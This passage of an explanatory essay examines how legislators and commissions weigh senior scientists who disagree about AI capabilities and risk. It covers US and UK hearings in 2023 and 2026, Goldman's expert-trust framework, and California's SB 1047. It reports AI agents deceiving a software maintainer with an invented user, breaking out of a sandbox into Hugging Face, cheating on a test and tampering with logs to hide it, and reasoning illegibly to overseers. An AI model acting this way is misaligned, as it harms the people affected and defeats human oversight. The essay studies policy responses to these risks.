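# How policymakers weigh divided senior scientists on what AI can do

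## What the scientists dispute and why officials find it hard to judge

Governments that want to regulate, fund or buy artificial intelligence (AI) depend on scientists to tell them what it can do. In 2026 the most senior scientists contradict one another in public. Some think AI systems may escape human control within a few years, while others equally senior call the idea science fiction. Officials can seldom repeat the scientists' work themselves, so they rely on procedures for taking advice from people who disagree: hearings, appointed commissions, jointly signed reports, formulas that merge several estimates into one, teams assigned to attack a conclusion, recorded votes, and direct tests of the disputed systems. Most of these procedures are older than modern AI and have long been used in climate science, epidemic control and financial supervision.

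Officials usually hear capability claims, which are statements about what an AI system can do now or will be able to do by a given date. Most concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Public debate conflates three questions: what present models can do, how fast they will improve, and how much harm will follow. Answering one does little to settle the others. For example, someone may think today's models are brilliant and still expect society to absorb them slowly, as it absorbed electricity. Another person may want strict laws because they think the models are unreliable.

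Even the question of pace involves several separate claims. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) divides the "superintelligence perspective" into three. The first is that AI will soon do most of the work of building better AI, a loop known as recursive self-improvement. The second is that this loop will quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. Williams points out that each claim combines a view about direction with a view about speed, so a witness can be right that AI will come to do AI research but wrong by twenty years about when.

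### Who holds what in late 2026

While at OpenAI, Paul Christiano developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. In November 2026 he delivered the Hinton Lectures, an annual public series in Toronto. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would decide what happens on Earth, as humans do now, and that nobody, not even an American president, could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

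Christiano's reason is mostly the pace at which AI could improve. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he argues that once AI can do all of AI research, each improvement supplies more and better automated researchers, who then make further improvements. OpenAI has predicted that it might reach that point within 18 months. Christiano's own estimate ranges from several months to several years, and he calls the evidence about the strength of this feedback loop very uncertain.

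Geoffrey Hinton, who hosts the series, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. He now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed, but he focuses more on whether people could control it than on when it will arrive. The journalist Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that he said being intelligent and "wanting what we want" are very different things, and that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. Christiano supported him with an example from a safety test by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent (a program that takes actions on its own) running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to a public software project, then invented a second user to persuade the human maintainer to accept it.

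Bengio's September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, gives the fullest account of how AI misbehavior could arise. Developers first train a model to imitate text written by people who were pursuing goals. They then train it by trial and error, rewarding it for finishing tasks and pleasing human raters. The finished system behaves as if it were still pursuing whatever earned reward. Staying in operation and gaining control of its surroundings help with almost any goal, so the system can act in these ways even though nobody asked it to. Larger models trained for longer are better at finding ways to reach their goals. Bengio concludes that misbehavior could become more severe as models become more capable, unless developers change how they train the most advanced ones.

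LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, blames the same events on bad engineering. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He considers such incidents entirely preventable.

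In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and his co-author Sayash Kapoor class AI with electricity and the internet, which they consider "normal" technologies even though they transformed societies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said "We're not AI skeptics" and granted that AI is advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. He takes recursive self-improvement seriously and allows that it could break his framework, but he denies that any milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He therefore disagrees with Christiano less about what models can do than about how quickly the world changes once they can do it.

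The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that current methods lead to general intelligence, and he has also campaigned for years for regulation, including in his 2024 book *Taming Silicon Valley*. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with Claude's help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called this amazing but gave reasons it might not carry over to other work. A gifted human had guided the process for months, and the proof relied on Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line, and on a library of more than two million lines of mathematics written for it. Medicine and business have nothing comparable. Marcus is close to LeCun on what current methods can achieve and to Bengio on the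 need for law, so an official who balances a panel with one optimist and one pessimist will leave his position out.

### What research says about the split

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field e-mailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and about a tenth in AI safety. They rated their familiarity with eight concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from the safety literature, and rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four short passages.

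The answers fell into two loose clusters. People who expected future AIs to be tools without drives of their own also tended to think catastrophic risks are overstated and to trust that an AI could be switched off. Those who expected self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems tended to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Overall, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

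Field's own explanation is unfamiliarity with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. (The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it at all.) Those who knew the idea better were less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation could easily run the other way, since people who already worry are the ones who read the safety literature. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The reading passages hardly changed anyone's views. Five minutes of reading is not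 much, but one would expect it to have some effect if ignorance were the main cause.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what people say unprompted, using interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast between 2018 and March 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's opinions on AI into chains of premises and sort the premises by type. They then used the models to compare 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, of which the models classified 7,526 as contradictory. Within those pairs, they looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled everything else. If people disagreed about each type of premise in proportion to how often they used it, the two columns below would match.

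| Type of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal belief (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Much of the scientists' discussion is about facts, but disputes over facts cause comparatively little of their conflict. For example, LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether a failure would be recoverable. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually, good AI systems to counter bad ones much as spam filters block spam, and breakthroughs to spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting lead. Yampolskiy holds that an existential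 failure allows no second try.

Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and the method can compare a remark from 2018 with one from 2026. Human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted chains, which supports the extraction step more than the later judgments about who contradicts whom. Still, the result fits the Hugging Face incident fairly well. LeCun and Bengio agree that the agents broke in, but LeCun blames poor containment and Bengio blames the way developers train agents. Those two diagnoses lead to different laws, and a fuller incident report would help only if it included evidence about the cause.

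### The novice and the two experts

The philosopher Alvin Goldman described the problem officials face in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). A novice hears opposite answers from two people who both claim expertise, and lacks the knowledge to judge the subject directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that could justify believing one over the other: the arguments the two experts give, the number of other experts who agree with each, other experts' appraisals of them, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Each kind gives an official some help in judging the AI dispute, but not much.

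Goldman accepted that a novice often cannot assess the premises of an expert's argument, and suggested watching who answers objections and who leaves them unanswered. He also saw that a quick debater can seem to have a good case without having one. In AI, the premises are frequently not visible at all. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their material rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. Other premises are known only inside companies. When OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results in October 2026, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, objected that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate. Rival scientists, like legislators, therefore could not tell whether the system was a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of a proof checker.

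Counting heads looks more objective. Goldman showed with a little probability theory why it can mislead. Let H be the disputed claim. Hearing that one expert believes H multiplies the odds on H by

P(she believes H | H is true) / P(she believes H | H is false).

If a second expert agrees, the odds that H is true are multiplied again. The ratio is how many times likelier he is to agree if H is true than if it is false, given that she already believes it. If he makes up his own mind, his ratio may be as large as hers, and two independent experts, each with a ratio of 3, together raise the odds ninefold. If he would follow her whether H is true or false, his ratio is 1, and neither his agreement nor that of a hundred others like him changes the odds. AI researchers share teachers, employers and social circles, and nobody has measured how independent their opinions are. The number of experts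 who agree also depends on who is asked. In Severin Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5 for the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people in industry averaged 3.57. Larger surveys of AI researchers exist, but their organizers also have to decide who counts as an expert.

Credentials help officials even less, because both sides have the best available. The three winners of the 2018 Turing Award have split two to one. CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* describes Bengio as the most cited scientist alive. Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, recalls that the journal *Science* described Jordan, a founder of modern machine learning, as the most influential computer scientist. Jordan calls superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Scientists earn these honors by inventing methods, and it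 is an open question whether the honors also indicate any skill at predicting what societies will do with those methods.

Officials cannot settle the dispute by discounting scientists who have a stake in it, because scientists on both sides do. Hinton lends his name to lectures whose backers include the AI Safety Foundation and the insurer Manulife, according to the foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit developing what it regards as a safer form of AI. RTL Today's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026) reports that Canada and Germany awarded LawZero C$300 million in September, the day after he spoke to AFP. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's non-profit and on its safety committee, and says that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. LeCun has a new company, AMI Labs,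 and complains that talk of extinction is terrible marketing for the whole industry. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) announced a book for 2027 that a sudden leap in AI would undermine. Marcus's readers come to him for skepticism. None of this shows that any of them is insincere.

Goldman had the highest hopes for track records. A novice who cannot check an astronomer's calculation can still see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. Forecasts about AI rarely set a date for such a check. In *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, Häggström (2026) counts Marcus among the commentators surprised by the Riemann proof. Marcus sees the proof as confirming his 2024 claim that methods that depend on checkable answers would help mathematics more than other fields. Both readings are defensible because Marcus had not stated his view as a yes-or-no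 prediction with a date.

Forecasts of catastrophe are even harder to score. Suppose development runs at full speed for three years and no takeover occurs. Christiano gave that outcome a probability of about one half, and a scientist who thinks takeover practically impossible would give it nearly one. That result would shift the odds towards the second scientist by a factor of only about two. A takeover would settle the matter, but too late for officials to use the answer.

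### Three tests for a mechanism

If officials cannot reliably tell which scientist is right, they have to rely more on the procedure through which they hear the scientists. Three tests show whether such a procedure has worked.

A forecasting procedure is accurate if its output matches what later happens. Officials can check a plain statement against the event itself. If the procedure gives probabilities, they need many forecasts to check its calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When the outcome is still unknown, the only evidence of accuracy is how the same procedure performed on similar questions.

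An advice mechanism is usable if the people making the decision can act on what it gives them. The advice must arrive before the decision, address the options available, and make clear how sure the experts are. The best sign of usability is a decision that would have gone differently without the advice, while praise from ministers is weak evidence.

An advisory body survives political pressure if it keeps its members, mandate and wording when a government or an industry dislikes its findings. Advice that one government welcomes may lead another to abolish the body. In mid-September 2026, after laboratory employees had resigned with public warnings, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Two days later, RTL Today reports, the president of the European Commission promised to invite the largest AI companies to talks on pacing their work.

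The tests can conflict. A committee can protect itself by agreeing on a text so vague that nobody objects and no later event refutes it, but that text is useless to anyone who has to make a decision. A single precise number is easy to act on, but if it proves wrong, it can easily be used against the people who produced it.

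## Legislative hearings with contradictory witnesses

Legislatures have long questioned experts who disagree in public hearings. In the United States Congress, the chair of the committee or subcommittee sets the subject and chooses most of the witnesses. The rules of both chambers let the minority party call its own witnesses, and in practice it often gets to choose one member of the panel. Every witness is therefore there because a politician expected the testimony to be useful.

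Witnesses file a written statement in advance and summarize it aloud in about five minutes. The House also requires witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants, payments from foreign governments, and any post as an officer or adviser of an organization with an interest in the subject. The rule does not mention shares, which may be the larger stake for a witness on AI. Members then take turns asking questions, usually with five minutes each, including the answers. Witnesses do not normally question one another, and a member facing four of them may have time for only one or two, so a claim can go unchallenged because nobody asked the witness who would have disputed it. Lying to Congress is a crime even when the witness is not under oath, but that does not cover sincere forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

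A hearing produces a transcript but usually no committee report, and members do not vote on which witness was right. There is therefore no way to score the accuracy of a hearing as a whole, only that of individual statements that are precise enough.

### The 2023 hearings

On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, along with Gary Marcus and IBM's Christina Montgomery. Altman was selling systems that Marcus considered unreliable by design, but the two largely agreed on policy. Both wanted a new federal agency to oversee the most capable models, while Montgomery preferred to regulate particular uses. Marcus also prompted one of the hearing's most useful exchanges. After the chair, Richard Blumenthal, asked about job losses, Marcus pointed out that Altman had answered without saying what his worst fear was. Altman then conceded that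 the industry could "cause significant harm to the world".

On 25 July the same subcommittee heard Yoshua Bengio, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. Bengio said he had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it might take only years or decades. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Nobody on the panel thought the dangers were overblown. Yann LeCun did, but he testified eight weeks later to a different committee, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, so a senator had to read two transcripts to compare his case with Bengio's. LeCun defended the open release of AI models and testified alongside Benjamin Jensen, who studies military strategy, and Jeffrey Ding, who studies Chinese technology.

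The two men did meet in public that June, at the Munk Debates, a ticketed event in Toronto. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion that AI research poses an existential threat, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it. Audience support for the motion fell from 67% to 64%.

The Senate also brought opposing experts together behind closed doors. Between September and December 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, held nine "AI Insight Forums". Technology executives dominated the first. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on Blumenthal's subcommittee, refused to attend a closed meeting with the companies. The forum of 6 December, on "doomsday scenarios", included Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone. It also included Andrew Ng, a co-founder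 of Google's main AI research group, who considers such fears far-fetched. Participants published written statements, but there is no public transcript, so outsiders cannot see how the two men answered each other.

These sessions had some influence on proposals but no visible effect on federal law. In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework with a licensing body much like the one Altman had suggested, but Congress did not enact it. In May 2024 Schumer's group published a "roadmap" that recommended large spending on AI research, without saying which of its guests had been right. By the time California's SB 1047 divided the scientists that year, they were arguing through open letters and social media. The transcripts are still useful for comparing a witness's statements over time. In May 2025, for example, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval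 before companies release models would be disastrous.

### A committee that reached a judgment

Select committees in the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, take evidence over several months and then publish conclusions, to which the government replies. The Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence for *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Some contributors took the risk of human extinction seriously, and others thought talk of it distracted from harms AI was already causing.

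The committee took a side and gave time frames for its judgments. It defined a catastrophe as thousands of deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, and considered one unlikely within three years, though it could not rule it out. It judged that risks to human existence were almost certain not to materialize within three years and highly unlikely to within ten. It also found that the government had focused too narrowly on high-stakes safety and should pay more attention to opportunities and nearer risks.

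A minister can use such advice because it comes with a threshold, a date and a degree of confidence. The three years end in February 2027, and no AI disaster on that scale has struck the UK so far, though this is only weak evidence of good judgment, as it would be for any forecast of no catastrophe. The committee also saw no warning signs of a rapid and uncontrollable growth in capabilities. That may have been fair in early 2024, but it would be hard to repeat after the summer of 2026. Most peers sit for life, so neither ministers nor companies could easily punish them for an unwelcome conclusion.

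### The warnings of autumn 2026

Washington's next large argument about AI began on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic after four months there and gave up his equity. Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that AI's builders sincerely think it could kill everyone before the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that several current employees publicly agreed. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could happen within the next few years. Another, Evan Hubinger, leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC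 a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable".

Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action but disagreed on what to do. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Representative Ted Lieu promoted a bipartisan bill requiring a "kill switch" that would let humans shut a system down. Republicans were also divided. Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session on AI, while Nathaniel Moran asked for prudence and said that AI needed to flourish. The House had four working days left before the midterm elections.

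On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on companies to slow down. He wrote that "even an extra year or two" spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk (PBS News, *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time*, 2026). Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the idea within hours, but Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed on legislation. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of negotiations in the Senate Commerce Committee that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared would leave the industry policing itself.

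President Trump had already told reporters on 10 September that he had no concerns about extinction and that his worry was losing to China. Four days later he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026). The speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed an emergency session, arguing that hasty regulation would lose the race with China, and suggested that Congress sit down with the heads of the AI companies. Sanders instead chose Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, for a private, hour-long briefing of senators planned for 16 September. Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, noted that no one from the leading AI companies was due to speak. Neither plan had an obvious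 place for scientists such as LeCun or Arvind Narayanan, who dispute the warnings on technical or economic grounds. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that a week after the planned briefing Sanders and his allies introduced their bill, which would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

A Senate Homeland Security subcommittee, now chaired by Hawley, held the public hearing on 30 September. Altman declined an invitation. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names five witnesses and quotes none of them doubting that the danger is serious. Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, described what the agents had done in July. OpenAI had started about 10,000 of them in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 joined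 a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days hiding it, partly by trying to interfere with the logs.

Painter's account bears on the dispute between LeCun and Bengio. The containment failed, as LeCun said. But a days-long effort to conceal cheating is hard to reconcile with his view that the agents only followed instructions, unless those instructions were far stranger than anyone has reported. LeCun might have a good answer, but he was not a witness at the hearing, and the senators did not hear one.

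Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting non-profit. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) he puts the chance that companies automate the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. How far officials should trust that estimate depends on how accurate his earlier forecasts have been. He expects people in such companies to become something like a board of directors, dependent on explanations written by AI. He also thinks alignment tests will become less useful as models get better at recognizing when they are being tested. He wants much more disclosure, since OpenAI gave METR only six days on its premises and let it examine only one of several incidents. He also wants the leading companies to cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to, for example, 10%.

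Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought fully automated AI researchers were possible within two years. Senator Ruben Gallego asked him how long it would be before AI systems communicated in ways people could not follow. He replied "Minus 12 months," explaining that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in a form that humans could not fully understand. Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos was more restrained, saying that in his experience AI makes attacks on industrial systems faster and easier but does not necessarily lead to new kinds of attack.

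The sharpest disagreement at the hearing was between senators, over China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that China would not slow down if America did. Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls its internet would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its economy. None of the witnesses Liu names was a specialist on China.

On 5 October the New York City Council summoned all 51 of its members to consider a package of AI bills, its first hearing of the whole council since 2022. Coxon came voluntarily, but the council subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Coxon thought humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI, and that Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three.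 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not say how large the risk was. Turner's most concrete evidence was about the Pentagon contract. He had written 25 pages of proposed terms and oversight measures, and Google signed the deal while two of its executives were still evaluating them. A subpoena is much more useful for testimony like this, about events that a witness took part in and other people can confirm or deny, than for an estimate of the chance of takeover, which compulsion does not make more reliable.

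### Reasons for disbelief

Members who rejected the warnings often did so without engaging with the technical argument, and some questioned motives. In *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026), Moreno, a Republican senator, asks how Amodei can invite Americans to put their savings into Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, while telling them its product might wipe them out. In Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Thomas Massie, a Republican leaving the House, instead complains that technology executives write the rules for their own industry and pay for politicians' campaigns.

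The two complaints imply opposite incentives. If warnings frighten investors, as Moreno's question assumes, they lose Amodei money and he has less reason to invent them. If they bring rules that hamper his competitors, as Massie suspects, he profits. Nobody has shown which effect is larger, so an official learns little from a chief executive's motives. Coxon's case is clearer. He gave up his shares, so he was unlikely to be lying for money, but sincere people are often wrong. Selection is also a problem, because a company with thousands of employees will probably have a few who are terrified of its product whether or not it is dangerous, and those are the ones who resign and testify. Hubinger and Marks said similar things while keeping their jobs, which helps a little, but a confidential survey of everyone in the laboratories would help much more.

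Other members objected to how extreme the warnings sounded. Solender quotes the senior Democrat on one committee, speaking anonymously, who said of Coxon "I think he's wrong" and added that people who bring such predictions usually damage their own credibility. The member is partly right, because past predictions of the end of the world have all failed and an unusual claim should start with a low probability. But the member counts the extremeness of the claim twice, first against the claim and then against the person making it. Suppose a legislator thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1%, and a witness is five times as likely to give this warning if the danger is real as if it is not. The odds go from 1 to 99 to 5 to 99, a probability of nearly 5%. Catastrophe is still unlikely, but the probability is high enough to change what a government should spend on prevention. If the legislator ignores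 the witness because the warning is extreme, the figure stays at 1% however grave the danger is, since an honest witness to a grave danger has to say alarming things.

It is also easy to misread how extreme the witnesses were, because their numbers refer to different events.

| Person | Estimate | Event | By when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coxon | more than 50% | humanity loses control of AI | no date |
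| Turner | about 33% | AI takeover | no date |
| Amodei, as Moreno cites him | 25% | AI goes "really, really badly" | no date |
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | within a decade |
| Kokotajlo | about 50% | AI research fully automated | end of 2028 |

Someone could hold all five views at once, because losing control need not end in extinction and automating research need not lead to either. Only two of the estimates have a deadline, and only Kokotajlo's could be checked soon.

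Party was a third influence on how policymakers received the warnings, though not a consistent one. Trump, Johnson and Moreno played the warnings down, and most of those demanding action were Democrats. Yet Hawley, a Republican, chaired the hearing that gave the warnings their most prominent platform, and the anonymous skeptic was a Democrat. A policymaker's party is not evidence of whether AI is dangerous. Knowing which party invited a witness helps a little in weighing the testimony, because it shows how the witness was chosen. If a chair only calls people who agree with the chair, their agreement adds almost no evidence.

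Two further replies changed the subject. Trump and Johnson answered a claim about danger with a claim about China. China is a serious reason to hesitate over a pause, but it has no bearing on whether people can control the technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticized "alarmism without solutions" in *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026). But a danger can be real before anyone knows what to do about it, and Kokotajlo had offered two remedies three days earlier. Bessent made a stronger point when he said that executives who want regulation should slow down themselves. What companies do against their own commercial interest is better evidence of what they believe than what they say. Even so, a company that believes its own warning may keep going because it fears being overtaken.

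Legislators had a better cue in the testimony itself, the difference between what witnesses had seen and what they inferred from it. Coxon told the New York council that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. Painter gave counts of agents and messages. Investigators with access could check such statements against company records, and a legislator who finds talk of extinction absurd could still act on them.

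### Expert information against stories

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank on AI policy to test what gets legislators' attention. They e-mailed more than 7,300 state legislators, nearly all of those in the United States, and randomly assigned each one to receive a story about AI, expert information, or general material as a control. The messages also varied in whether they presented AI as an ethical question or as one of economic competition. The researchers then recorded who followed the links to policy material or signed up for a webinar. Stories attracted about as much interest as expert information, and both attracted more than the control message.

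This comparison is stronger evidence than watching hearings could provide, because the assignment was random and the sample included nearly the whole profession. But it measured whether legislators clicked a link, not whether they changed their minds, and the e-mails did not set one expert against another. Still, if a story attracts as much attention as expertise, the side with incidents to describe has an advantage whether or not it is right. Those who fear AI could cite a swarm of agents breaking into a company, which was both a vivid story and real evidence, while those who expect AI to spread slowly and manageably have mostly statistics and an absence of disasters. Hawley's hearing used the break-in as its main example, which suited the first group well.

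### Proposals for a select committee

Many members who disagreed about the danger agreed that Congress needed a better place to discuss it. Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI in September, and Senator Ben Ray Luján called for one in the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Even the anonymous skeptic was in favor, because the new panel could "do that work for me" and spare the member's staff from learning the subject. Some colleagues privately resisted because it might take jurisdiction from their committees.

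In November the Democrats won both chambers, and they take control and gain subpoena power on 3 January 2027. On 20 November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to proceed, according to Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026), and by early December the select committee on AI remained a proposal. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists the most prominent testimony on the calendar, which concerned the chipmaker Nvidia's compliance with export controls and so did little to settle what AI can do. In the House, two Democrats and Moran were starting a caucus on AI safety, but a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot compel anyone to testify.

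Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint House-Senate committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946. With a permanent staff and years to work, members could recall witnesses, hear from opponents they had missed and publish a conclusion, as the Lords did. The atomic energy committee knew its subject well, but critics came to see it as a promoter of the industry it was meant to oversee, and Congress abolished it in 1977.

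## Appointed commissions and the choice of their members

A governor or minister who appoints a commission chooses the people who will write its report, whereas a congressional committee has to work with the members voters elected. When scientists are as divided as they are over AI, the choice of members can determine much of what a commission concludes, even before its first meeting.

Governments do not choose commission members at random, but even if they did, the result could depend on who counts as an expert. Suppose a government draws 60 experts at random from a pool, and the panel calls a danger serious only if at least 31 of them agree. If 45% of the pool thinks the danger is serious and members vote independently, the panel has about an 18% chance of reaching 31 votes. If 55% of the pool thinks so, the chance is about 74%. Deciding whether economists or safety researchers count as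 experts on AI might be enough to move the pool that far.

The US Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires federal committees, but not state ones, to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented", and usually to meet in public. The Act does not define "points of view", and courts have often hesitated to say how much balance is enough. Environmental groups invoked it in 2025 against a climate panel that the Energy Department had filled with five critics of mainstream climate science.

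Disclosure rules help readers discount advice from people who stand to gain from it, but they mostly cover jobs, grants and shares. Scientists who have spent years telling the press that a danger is either imaginary or imminent also have their reputations at stake, but they don't have to declare this.

Minority reports at least make a split visible. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to explain the 2008 crash, published two dissents with its 2011 report. All six members appointed by Democratic leaders backed the main report, and all four appointed by Republican leaders dissented. Readers could see this divide, but they still had to work out who was right about the crash.

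### SB 1047 and the scientists

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill aimed at AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety protocol, keep the ability to shut down models they controlled, and hire outside auditors every year. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if their models caused harm or imminent threats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the field.

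Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024), calling it "the bare minimum". They pointed out that companies would assess their own risks and would not need permission to train or release a model. They thought some catastrophic risks could emerge within years, and predicted that removing the bill's basic measures would look like an even bigger mistake within a year, once more capable systems were on sale.

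The bill's best-known opponent in California was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection, ImageNet, helped start the boom in deep learning. She argued in *Fortune* that holding developers responsible for what others did with their models, and requiring a way to shut those models down, would damage open-source software and university research. Andrew Ng wanted the state to regulate harmful uses and leave the general technology alone. Yann LeCun thought the bill rested on an illusion about existential risk. Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *Fortune*, calling the bill a "light touch" first step.

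The two camps therefore disagreed about the harm the bill would do as well as the danger from AI. Li could have agreed with Bengio that there was a fair chance of catastrophe and still opposed the bill, if she thought it would ruin open research without preventing much. Several California members of Congress also opposed the bill, led by Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. After the Assembly softened the text in August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the changes but still saw "substantial problems" in how the bill worked. The legislature passed it at the end of the month, and the technology industry lobbied intensely for a veto (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*).

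### The veto and the working group

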